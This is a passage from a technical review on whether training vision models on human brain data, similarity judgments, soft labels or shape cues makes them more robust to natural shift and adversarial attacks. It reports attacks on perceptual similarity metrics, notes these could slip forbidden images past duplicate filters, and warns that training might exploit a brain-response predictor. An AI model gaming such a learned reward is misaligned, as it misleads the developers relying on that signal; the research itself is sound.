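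Nobody can scan a rater for every answer a model produces during training, so in practice a predictor would have to estimate $B$, as predictors did in the mouse, monkey and fMRI studies. The networks in those studies only had to imitate the predictor's output, but here training would search for answers that raise it. This resembles an adversarial attack on the predictor, and it may find answers that the predictor scores highly but that would not produce the predicted response in a real brain. The term that keeps the model close to its earlier version limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

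Donoso suggests starting with existing models that predict brain activity, then adding EEG to rating sessions that developers already plan to run, and collecting larger datasets only if those trials succeed. The classifier studies show that such trials will need shuffled and random signals as controls. Without them, a developer could easily attribute an improvement to the brain data when any extra training signal would have produced it.

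## Training networks on human similarity judgments

Researchers can learn how people perceive pictures by asking them which ones are alike, which is far cheaper than recording brain activity. The ordinary labels used to train networks identify one photograph as a lizard and another as a lettuce, but they don't show that the lizard has more in common with an owl than with the lettuce.

### Judgments as messages over a noisy channel

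Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, used information theory to work out when human similarity judgments should help a learner. They imagine a teacher and a student who know the same $n$ objects. The teacher sees a new object that the student can't. The student may only ask whether the new object is closer to one known object or to another, so each answer is one bit. If the two organise objects identically and describe each with $d$ numbers, the student needs at least on the order of $d \log n$ answers to find where the new object belongs.

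Now suppose that teacher and student would disagree on a fraction $e$ of these questions. For the student, that fraction of the bits arrives flipped. Engineers call this a binary symmetric channel. Its capacity, the useful information in each bit sent, is

$$C(e) = 1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

and the student needs at least $1/C$ answers for every one that would have been enough with perfect agreement.

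| Share of judgments that differ | Capacity | Answers needed per useful bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.9 |

When a student's disagreement with the teacher rises from 10% to 30%, each of the teacher's answers becomes less than a quarter as useful. Beyond 50% the answers become more useful again, because a student who knows that most of them are flipped can reverse them all. A student who disagrees with the teacher 90% of the time can therefore learn as fast as one who disagrees 10% of the time. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that learning from a few examples should follow a U-shaped curve, with the worst results at 50% agreement. If so, making a very unhuman network somewhat more human-like could make it worse at learning from a few examples.

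The derivation treats disagreements as random and independent, but those of real networks follow patterns. A network that groups pictures by their backgrounds will repeatedly make mistakes on the same kinds of picture, and more questions of that kind won't correct it. The student also needs a rough estimate of how often it disagrees, and nothing in ordinary training would make a network reverse the answers it gets. Another reason to doubt the left arm of the U more than the right is that a network that organised objects at random would agree with people half the time. To agree much less often, it would have to organise them in almost the opposite way to people.

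### A comparison of 491 models

To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths took 491 published image classifiers and measured how well each one's similarities matched more than 425,000 judgments from about 1,200 people. They then looked at how well the models learned new categories from a few examples, and at three tests of natural shift. One was ImageNet-A, the set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to get wrong. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, statues and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. The average accuracies, in per cent, of the five most aligned models, the five closest to the average and the five least aligned were:

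| Alignment with people | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 59.9 | 61.6 | 48.1 |
| Average | 10.3 | 39.2 | 26.9 |
| Lowest | 30.9 | 51.3 | 38.1 |

These differences are large, but much of them may reflect the models' general quality. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs correlated with accuracy on the three tests at 0.81 to 0.86. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore held ordinary accuracy constant and measured how well a U-shaped function of alignment predicted the remaining variation in test accuracy. The correlations fell to between 0.17 and 0.24, which means the function explained about 3% to 6% of that variation. On ImageNet-A, alignment itself predicted accuracy better than the U-shaped function did.

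The test also placed the bottom of the U at the average model, whereas the theory places it at 50% agreement. The low end includes every model in the BEiT family, all of which have very low alignment and learn well from few examples. They may just be good models that organise pictures differently from people, and nobody has shown that they reverse human judgments. Models from the same family tended to cluster together, so the 491 results are far from independent. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet improved both alignment and learning from few examples, and a shared cause like that would produce a correlation even if alignment had no effect on learning.

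Sucholutsky and Griffiths's result on ImageNet-A concerns natural shift, although they describe it as robustness to "natural adversarial attacks". For deliberate attacks they offer only a theorem that a better-aligned student will on average disagree less with its teacher, even on the worst image. The proof again assumes that disagreements are independent. Suppose a student disagrees on 10% of judgments and is asked 1,000 questions about each image. A typical image will then produce about 100 disagreements, with a standard deviation of 9.5, and even the worst of a million images will produce only about 150. A real attacker looks for an image that produces far more disagreements, but the proof assumes that no such image exists.

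### AligNet: from 1,854 pictures to ten million judgments

A better test is to change a network's alignment with human perception and measure what else changes. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this for several widely used image models with a method called AligNet. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, by team members Lampinen and Greff (2025), gives an example of what AligNet was meant to correct. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

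The human data came from THINGS, a public collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made among pictures of 1,854 objects. This is a small number of pictures, and Lampinen and Greff explain that a powerful model trained directly on the choices quickly overfits and forgets many of its earlier skills. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried this direct training on two models with many settings. In almost every case, the model became worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example each.

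They therefore began by building a teacher from SigLIP-So400m, a large model that had learned to match pictures with captions. They left the model itself unchanged and trained only a small adapter on top of it. If $x_i$ is the model's list of numbers for picture $i$, the adapter computes $x_i' = Wx_i + b$. The similarity of two pictures is $S_{ij} = x_i' \cdot x_j'$, and the probability that $i$ and $j$ are the closest pair among three pictures is

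$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

If the similarities are 2 for fox and cat, 1 for cat and starfish and 0 for fox and starfish, the teacher picks the starfish as the odd one out with a probability of 67%. The team fitted $W$ and $b$ to estimates of how likely people were to make each choice, so the teacher also learned which triplets people disagree on. A penalty kept $W$ close to a simple rescaling, which preserved most of the original model's near-neighbour relationships between pictures. The adapter raised agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would score 33.3%, and the noise ceiling is 66.7%.

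The teacher then replaced the human participants. The team ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through it and sorted them into clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's three probabilities for each triplet. Like the predicted brain responses in the previous section, the "human" signal is a network's extrapolation from a much smaller set of human data.

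In the last step, the team used distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the outputs of another. Each student model adjusted all its weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_s^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_s^{\text{student}}\right) + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

over batches of $B$ triplets. The first term is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and grows as they move apart. The second keeps the weights near their original values $\theta_0$, so that the student doesn't lose its earlier abilities.

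### What changed in the students

To find out how much the human data mattered, the team repeated the distillation with a teacher that had no adapter and so had learned nothing from the human choices. Agreement with people on THINGS, in per cent, was:

| Student | Before | Taught without human data | Taught with AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, an ImageNet classifier | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
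| SigLIP, trained on captions | 43.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 |

The human choices clearly account for most of the improvement in two of the three students and about half in the classifier. The team also took pairs of photographs that the two versions of ViT-B judged very differently and asked 49 people to rate how similar the photographs in each pair were. Every participant gave higher ratings, on average, to the pairs that the AligNet version placed closer together.

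After training, the student models represented pictures of the same kind of thing more similarly and pictures of different kinds less similarly. The original ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of shared colours, textures or backgrounds; after training, it placed them near other animals. The change was largest for broad distinctions. In a new set of judgments from 473 people, the original models matched people's choices among very different objects between 36% and 57% of the time. AligNet raised this to between 66% and 69%, above the 61.9% that people reached with one another. Models can score higher than people without being more human-like, because the score counts matches with the majority answer. A system that has learned what most people say can predict that answer better than one person with individual quirks.

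The students also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. On the broad distinctions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. This could help people working with such a model, since it would more often be uncertain about cases that they also find hard.

Better agreement came with better performance on some other tasks. In one-shot learning, where a model sees a single labelled example of each category, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising breeds of cats and dogs. But students of the teacher without human data did nearly as well at one-shot learning, so most of this gain did not come from human judgments. Adding the human data brought a small but fairly consistent further improvement, in 80 of 110 combinations.

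### Natural shift improved, and nobody ran an attack

AligNet also improved every model on all four BREEDS tests of natural distribution shift, in which a model learns a broad category such as "dog" from some breeds and has to recognise it in others. Even the SigLIP model used to build the teacher did better after training on the labels it had helped to produce. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as a hint that the human part of those labels matters here.

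On ImageNet-A, AligNet raised accuracy for all the models in the main comparison, by up to 9.5 percentage points, but they remained far below human accuracy, which Hendrycks and colleagues estimated at about 90%. A SigLIP model of the common ViT-B size reached 37% with AligNet. A CLIP model of the same size, trained on pictures and captions with no similarity judgments, had already reached 50%. The benefit seems to shrink as the starting model improves. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained almost nothing on ImageNet-A and similar tests, and sometimes got worse. On corrupted pictures and artistic renditions, the average gain was under two points, and the SigLIP models lost a little accuracy. Muttenthaler and colleagues explain that AligNet gives a model clearer concepts, which don't help when the difficulty comes from the corruption or style of the picture.

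The comparison between teachers covers agreement with people and one-shot learning, but not ImageNet-A. The gain on ImageNet-A could therefore come as much from distilling a strong model as from human judgments. The gain in one-shot learning came largely from distillation.

Neither the AligNet paper nor its supplement reports accuracy under optimised attacks such as PGD or AutoAttack. The paper's claim that AligNet's robustness gains are "comparable to state-of-the-art methods" refers to natural distribution shift, and one of the methods compared is adversarial training, which is designed to resist optimised attacks. On ImageNet-A, an ordinary ViT-B scored 11.3%, an adversarially trained one 8.8%, and the AligNet version 15.2%. The drop from adversarial training fits Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that it lowers accuracy on that test.

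There are reasons to expect this training to give little protection against tiny changes to an image. The student learns from the triplets how unaltered photographs relate to one another, but the triplets don't limit how far a tiny change can move a photograph inside the network. The training also reorganised the later layers most. AligNet changed scores by less than two points in every category on a test of human judgments about small distorted image patches, which used the first five layers of each model. A network could therefore remain just as sensitive to faint patterns after the training.

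### Labels that record human doubt

Human judgments can also enter training through the labels themselves. A standard label gives one category a probability of 1 and all the others 0, even for a blurry picture that a quarter of people would call something else. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, replaced such labels with the full spread of human answers. They collected 511,400 answers for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, about 51 for each picture, and trained networks to minimise

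$$-\sum_{c} p_{\text{human}}(c \mid x)\,\log p_{\text{model}}(c \mid x)$$

where $c$ runs over the ten categories. If 40 of 50 people call a picture a cat and 10 call it a dog, the loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on the human labels and on standard labels for the same pictures. The human labels raised accuracy for every network on every test set. On other CIFAR-10 pictures, the average gain was one point, from 83.5% to 84.5%. On pictures further from the training data, such as gazelles that should be classified as deer and zebras as horses, the gain was two points, from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks' second guesses improved more, by about five points, and the networks were much less confident when wrong.

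Those last effects may matter more for safety than a percentage point or two of accuracy, because a system that reports low confidence on an ambiguous picture gives its operators a chance to step in. Labels of this kind would also cost less than they seem to, because companies that pay several people to label each picture already collect the disagreements and usually discard them.

Any label that spreads probability over several categories might provide some of the benefit. Peterson and colleagues compared their labels with mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, and with a single average of the human answers for each category. For one network, a DenseNet, the mismatch with human answers on held-out pictures was 0.32 with the human labels for each picture, 0.36 with mixup and 0.39 with category averages (lower is better). On a new set of photographs with standard labels, the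 figures were much closer together, at 0.40, 0.43 and 0.42. Human labels for each picture therefore help a network predict people's answers, but improve its predictions of the correct label less.

Peterson and colleagues also report greater resistance to adversarial attacks, but their paper appeared before AutoAttack, and a network trained on soft labels can look robust without being so. Defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner broke completely, also trained networks on labels that spread probability over several categories. Its soft labels came from a network instead of people, and it used them differently, so its failure doesn't refute the later result.

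### Attacks on learned measures of similarity

Some systems have the single job of predicting which pictures people will find alike, so they offer the most direct test of whether learning from these judgments brings robustness. One of the best known is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), from 2018. It compares the activity that two pictures produce inside a network, because a comparison pixel by pixel agrees poorly with people. DreamSim, from 2023, joins the lists of numbers from three large image models into one list $f(x)$ and defines the distance between two pictures as

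$$d(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \cos\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big)$$

DreamSim was trained on NIGHT, a dataset in which people saw a reference picture with two variations and chose the one closer to the reference. DreamSim makes the same choice as people 96.2% of the time.

In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked the reference picture and left the two variations unchanged. The table shows the percentage of choices that still matched people's at each L2 budget. It includes their own measure (LipSim) and two of the three models that DreamSim builds on.

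| Measure | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 0.9 |
| DINO | 94.5 | 81.9 | 59.0 | 19.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 95.5 | 72.3 | 42.3 | 11.8 |
| LipSim | 85.6 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 72.2 |

The largest of these budgets, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each colour value by about 1.3 steps of brightness. The picture looks the same to people, but DreamSim's agreement with them drops from almost perfect to almost none. The attacker finds a version of the picture on which nearly every judgment is wrong, which the theorem about average alignment rules out by assuming that disagreements are independent. Of the models compared, DreamSim agrees with people best on unaltered pictures, but it is less robust than either DINO or OpenCLIP alone.

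In another experiment, Ghazanfari and colleagues altered 500 pictures to maximize their DreamSim distance from the originals, limiting each change to an L2 norm of 1.0. The average distance rose from 0 to about 0.6, which normally separates pictures of plainly different things. An attacker could use this method to get a copied or forbidden picture past a filter that looks for near-duplicates.

LPIPS has the same weakness. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examines cases where all the measures matched people's judgments about which of two pictures is closer to a reference. Changes too faint for people to see often reversed the measures' rankings. LPIPS can also go wrong when a picture shifts by a single pixel, without an attack.

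### Robust versions, and where their robustness comes from

Several groups have tried to repair these measures. E-LPIPS applies many random transformations to the pictures before comparing them. Another version adds filters that reduce the effect of one-pixel shifts. *R-LPIPS* (2023) uses adversarial training. The evidence for all of these repairs comes from experiments.

LipSim comes with a proof. Ghazanfari and colleagues built it from layers that cannot enlarge a difference between two inputs, so that

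$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2$$

for every change $\delta$. They also scale each list $f(x)$ to length 1. The difference between the two distances that decide a choice is then

$$d(x, x_0) - d(x, x_1) = f(x) \cdot \big(f(x_1) - f(x_0)\big)$$

A change of size $\|\delta\|_2$ to the reference picture $x$ can move this by at most $\|\delta\|_2 \, \|f(x_0) - f(x_1)\|_2$. The choice therefore can't reverse as long as the change is smaller than

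$$R = \frac{|d(x,x_0) - d(x,x_1)|}{\|f(x_0) - f(x_1)\|_2}$$

If the two variations are 0.30 and 0.20 from the reference, and their lists are 0.5 apart, then $R$ is 0.2, so no attack with an L2 norm below 0.2 can succeed.

The proof guarantees much less robustness than the attack results suggest. For the LipSim model that scores 85.6% on unaltered pictures, the proof covers 62.9% of choices at an L2 budget of about 0.14 but only 11.2% at about 0.42. Yet an attack with a budget of 0.5 lowered the model's score only to 82.9%. The model's real robustness lies between the guarantee and the attack result. Training the model to separate the two distances by a wider margin raised the guaranteed share at 0.42 to 23.5%, but lowered agreement on unaltered pictures by about three points.

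LipSim learned to imitate DreamSim's output and then trained on the same human judgments, from NIGHT, of which pictures are alike. Under an attack that left DreamSim with 1% agreement with those judgments, LipSim kept 72%. Since both systems used the same human data, the difference comes from the constraint on LipSim's layers, which stops small changes from adding up. The constraint also lowers agreement with people on ordinary pictures by more than ten points.

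These measures may be more useful in adversarial training. *R-LPIPS* describes a method that lets the attacker change a training picture by up to a set LPIPS distance, instead of a fixed amount per pixel, so human judgments define which changes the network should ignore. Networks trained this way also resisted kinds of attack that were not used in training. But when LPIPS assigns a large distance to an invisible change, the training attacks leave that change out, and the network does not learn to resist it. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* therefore proposes that more robust similarity measures could lead to stronger defences.

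## Shape, texture and the visual detail people rely on

Training a network on human similarity judgments shows it which pictures belong together, but not which details to use to recognise them. A network could learn that a lizard is more like an owl than a lettuce and still recognise the lizard by its skin texture. Other researchers have tried to change which details a network uses, mostly by making it rely more on shape and less on surface texture.

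### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on pictures with the texture removed. The networks recognised black silhouettes and line drawings much less well than people did, but this might have been because they had never seen such pictures in training. The team therefore used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to make pictures whose shape and texture conflict. A standard ResNet-50 labelled one of these, a cat with elephant skin, "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

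The full test has 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday categories. Ten people saw each one for a fraction of a second and clicked on a category, after the researchers had told them that no answer was right or wrong. Shape bias is then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ counts the answers that match the object's shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ those that match its texture. Answers that match neither drop out. A network with 300 shape answers, 500 texture answers and 480 others scores 37.5%, and so does one with 30, 50 and 1,200. The score therefore measures a preference between two cues, not how well a network uses either.

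People scored 95.9%. The four networks scored between 17.2% (VGG-16) and 42.9% (AlexNet), with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

ImageNet seems to encourage this. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of anything large, still includes the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. The review *What do visual neural networks learn* (2025) notes that networks can also still recognize a picture when its patches are randomly shuffled in a way that disrupts human recognition. It concludes that networks have learned fairly low-level cues that work extremely well on internet photographs but badly on many other pictures that people find easy.

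### Training on stylised pictures

Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly preserved the outlines but made texture useless for identifying the object. The network limited to small patches scored only 10% on these pictures, which confirms that recognizing them takes more than local texture. A ResNet-50 trained on them reached a shape bias of 81%, though its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%.

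Training on both ordinary and stylised pictures kept accuracy at 74.6% and lowered the ImageNet-C error score from 76.7 to 69.3, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. ImageNet-C measures robustness to natural shift, not to attacks. Results improved strongly on 13 of its 15 corruptions, although the network had trained on none of them. Geirhos and colleagues explain that noise, rain and snow easily distort texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable, and they suggest that people are robust for the same reason.

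In one exception, the network trained only on stylised pictures did worse than the standard one on blurred pictures, which doesn't fit their explanation well. Blur removes fine texture and leaves the coarse outline, so a network that relied on overall shape should have done especially well. The team suggests that the network had come to depend on sharp edges, which are common in paintings.

### More shape bias without more robustness

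Stylising images makes shape the more reliable cue, but it also shows the network a much greater variety of pictures, which could improve robustness by itself. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these effects with edge maps, black-and-white outline drawings made from photographs. Edge maps remove texture without adding any variety of style. Training on edge maps should therefore improve robustness if shape bias causes it.

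The team trained versions of ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet categories, first on the altered pictures and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. They counted shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict pictures and measured accuracy on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The shape bias column shows values calculated from their counts with the usual formula.

| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
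|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps more than tripled a network's shape bias, but its accuracy on corrupted pictures fell slightly. The most robust network had the lowest shape bias of the five trained on altered pictures. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that training on varied styles makes networks robust, as long as the pictures still look enough like photographs, and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

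Part of their argument depends on how the test is scored. They describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the stylised one because it gave more shape answers, 46 against 34. The usual formula reverses that order, since the stylised network almost never chose the texture. Another of their tests supports their ranking. When they cut pictures into 16 squares and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape but not the local texture, the edge-map network got 28% right and the stylised network 36%. The comparison with ordinary training doesn't depend on this choice of scoring, and it is enough to show that a large rise in shape bias need not make a network more robust to corruption.

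The team also found that an ordinary network already contains useful features that it barely uses. They kept almost all of its weights fixed and adjusted only the numbers that scale and shift the activity of each feature. Tuning these numbers on blurred pictures raised accuracy under blur from 43% to 77%, though this is not a practical defence because the network was tuned on the same corruption it was tested on. Tuning the same numbers on stylised pictures raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400, so the network didn't have to learn to recognise shape from scratch either.

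### The band of detail people use

"Shape" and "texture" are loose terms. A picture of many bottles packed together, for example, can count as a texture made of shapes. Spatial frequency is easier to measure. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, from broad to fine, and a pattern's spatial frequency is the number of cycles, or repeats, across the picture. A picture 224 pixels wide can hold patterns of up to 112 cycles.

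Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies people and networks need to recognize objects, using a method from hearing research called critical band masking. They converted 1,100 photographs to grey, lowered the contrast to a fifth, and added random noise limited to one band of frequencies. They tested seven bands, each one octave wide, so the highest frequency in a band was twice the lowest. Fourteen people with no time limit and 76 networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. For each band, the team measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in a band is enough, the observer depends on that band.

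Plotted against frequency, this sensitivity forms a hump, called the observer's channel. The team fitted a bell curve to it and took the width at half its height:

$$\text{width in octaves} = 2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the curve. The human channel was 1.0 octave wide and lay at about 28 to 56 cycles per picture, so noise much coarser or finer than that hardly affected people. Earlier studies had found a similarly narrow channel for reading letters. The networks' channels were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide. Six octaves span a factor of 64 between the coarsest and finest detail, compared with a factor of two for people.

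Networks with narrower channels had more shape bias. Channel width alone explained 29% of the differences in shape bias between networks, and width, position and peak sensitivity together explained 51%. This fits the idea that networks pick up texture through fine detail that people don't use.

Worst-case robustness showed the opposite pattern among ten versions of ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training. The more robust versions had wider channels, further from the human width. The same three properties explained 66% of the differences in accuracy under attack, but three unrelated measurements would explain about a third of the variation among ten networks by chance. For networks without adversarial training, width didn't predict robustness, though most of them were so fragile that there was little variation to predict.

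Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrowing a network's channel to the human width might make it more robust. But when Shao and colleagues steered networks towards the human band, the networks became easier to attack. Scrambling only the human band in the training pictures also reduced robustness, though less than scrambling the coarsest patterns did. The band matters a great deal for human recognition, but it doesn't seem to give networks any special protection against attacks.

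### Learning from blurred and noisy pictures

Human vision may also be robust because people often have to see in poor conditions. Tong and Jang (2026), in *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, propose that people learn robustness this way, and that networks trained with similar challenges should become both more robust and more human-like. They emphasize blur. Nearly all ImageNet photographs are sharp, but people see much of the world blurred, including objects nearer or further than the one in focus. Thompson (2021), in *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, makes a related argument about noise, which people tolerate but standard networks do not.

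In the main experiment on blur, Jang and Tong (2024, *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*) trained eight kinds of network on three sets of pictures. One set was entirely sharp. For the "weak blur" set, they based the amount of blur on how blurry an object usually appears just before someone looks at it, which they estimated from eye-tracking records of people walking, making a sandwich or ordering coffee. About 69% of these pictures stayed sharp. For the "strong blur" set, they imitated the loss of resolution away from the point of gaze by applying five levels of blur equally often, from none to a standard deviation of 8 pixels.

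Strong blur brought the share of shape decisions above 60%, while weak blur raised it only a little. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, also found only a slight effect from mixing sharp and blurred pictures, so the amount of blur probably matters. This slightly weakens the ecological argument, because the blur level taken most directly from measurements of daily life had the smaller effect. The strong blur has a basis in peripheral vision, but people can move their eyes to see an object sharply, and the network could not.

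Training on blur improved accuracy on 14 of 19 kinds of corruption. Strong blur helped with several kinds of pixel noise that the networks hadn't been trained on, and the networks' errors became more like people's. The training didn't help with fog, frost, snow or low contrast, which limits its value for something like a car's camera. It also made the networks' units respond to a wider range of frequencies, so a shift towards coarse detail may matter more for shape bias than a narrow channel does.

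The evidence that relying on shape or coarse detail helps against attacks is weak. Strong blur raised accuracy under PGD from 13.6% to 19.6% at a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. Shao and colleagues found no gain at budgets of 1/255 to 7/255 when they trained networks partly on filtered pictures, including ones that kept mainly coarse detail. But Jang and Tong point out that adversarial training can increase shape bias. This may be why Hoak and colleagues found shape-bias benchmarks among the best predictors of accuracy under attack.

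### Growing up with poor eyesight

Newborns have blurry vision that sharpens over years. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) describes training that follows the same order, starting with heavily blurred pictures and gradually sharpening them. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply a similar schedule, with colour added over time, to networks that learn from unlabelled videos.

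Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, went further and modelled three abilities from birth to age 25: sharpness, colour vision and sensitivity to contrast. In their main version, each pass through the training pictures stands for two months of life. To imitate weak contrast vision at age $t$, they split a picture into its striped patterns and delete every pattern weaker than

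$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(\lfloor t/\lambda \rfloor,\, 1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern and $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much the "newborn" network misses and how fast it improves. As $C_t$ approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and the network receives the full image.

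A ResNet-50 trained normally had a shape bias of 0.34. The main developmental version reached 0.83 but was about four points less accurate. A version with a longer infancy reached 0.90, close to human adults. One with a shorter infancy reached 0.70 and was two points more accurate than the normally trained network. In smaller experiments, poor contrast vision alone produced a shape bias of 0.73, while blur alone produced 0.41. Lu and colleagues explain that weak patterns mostly carry texture, even when they are coarse, whereas strong coarse patterns carry an object's overall structure.

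They also presented the same range of degraded pictures in random order. Shape bias was lower than with the natural order, so variety can't explain the whole effect. This comparison comes closest to answering Mummadi and colleagues, but only partly, because it measured shape bias and their challenge was about robustness. The result is also hard to reconcile with earlier work by Jang and Tong, whose networks quickly lost the ability to recognise blurred objects once they were trained on sharp ones. The slow development of contrast vision in Lu's training may explain the difference.

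The developmental network was at least about twice as accurate as the ordinary one on severely degraded pictures. Developmental training also raised accuracy under PGD from 11% to 39%, but again at a budget of only 0.001. Lu and colleagues report that the network beat adversarially trained networks on "black-box attacks", but these were only random noise, which tests robustness to natural shift. Their results are good evidence that this training helps in bad viewing conditions, but its value against a standard attack is unknown.

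### Shape in larger models

Some larger networks have become more shape-biased without any of these methods. In Subramanian and colleagues' comparison, vision transformers and scaled-up convolutional networks chose shape more often than most ordinary convolutional networks. Greater shape bias did not generally bring robustness to attacks, since most of the networks tested did poorly under PGD unless they had strong adversarial training.

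Lu and colleagues also tested three vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. All three had less shape bias on cue-conflict pictures than the developmental network. The team then used IllusionBench, 6,874 scenes whose parts together form the shape of something else, such as a cat or a guitar hidden in a city view. The developmental network named the hidden shape in 36% of pictures, Gemini in 21%, GPT-4o in 15% and Llama in 12%. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures scored 14%, despite its high score on the cue-conflict test. Stylised training may therefore teach a network to ignore texture without teaching it to put a whole shape together. If so, the weak link between cue-conflict scores and robustness doesn't rule out a benefit from perceiving whole shapes.

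The comparison is not entirely fair to the vision-language models. Lu and colleagues say the models were told to look for the shape, but the instruction they print only asks for one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and a model that named the scene may also have seen the shape. All three models are also far behind the leading systems of late 2026. Most of the newer models that Athreya and Malladi tested beat people at recognising silhouettes, so many models can now use shape when a picture offers little else. That result doesn't show whether they prefer shape when texture suggests a different answer. The abstract of *Scaling Laws vs. Neural Laws*, a 2026 plenary talk at the leading computer vision conference CVPR, argues that models matching human accuracy on ImageNet use visual strategies strikingly different from people's, and that the difference grows with scale.

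Lu and colleagues ran their attacks on the developmental networks and matched controls, but not on GPT-4o, Gemini or Llama, so their results don't show whether vision-language models that do better on the shape tests are also more robust. Neither the shape tests nor the attacks included image generators.

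## Whether human-likeness and robustness go together across models

Most of the experiments so far changed one network and compared it with a version that lacked the change. Researchers can also score many finished models for human-likeness and robustness, and check whether the two go together. If they do, human-like perception might be making models more robust, which would make human-likeness a route to safety. Or defending models against attacks might be making their perception more human-like. Either explanation could be true without the other, and a correlation across models wouldn't show which one is.

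### Alignment scores as predictors of robustness

Hoak and colleagues ran the broadest test of the first claim. Of the 240 models they could download from Brain-Score, they kept 144, dropping those that couldn't do the ImageNet task and those with masked gradients, including the VOne networks. Most were convolutional networks, with some transformers and hybrids. For each model, they averaged its scores on the neural, behavioural and engineering benchmarks separately (105 benchmarks in all) and compared each average with the model's accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows how much of the variance in that accuracy each average explained at three perturbation budgets.

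| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of the three relationships was statistically significant at 1/255, which is still a weak attack. At the two smaller budgets, the best predictor was the engineering average, which mostly measures accuracy on ordinary and degraded pictures. A very weak attack leaves much of a model's ordinary accuracy intact, so better classifiers start with an advantage. Some of the small neural and behavioural effects may have the same cause, which would explain why they fade as the attack grows stronger.

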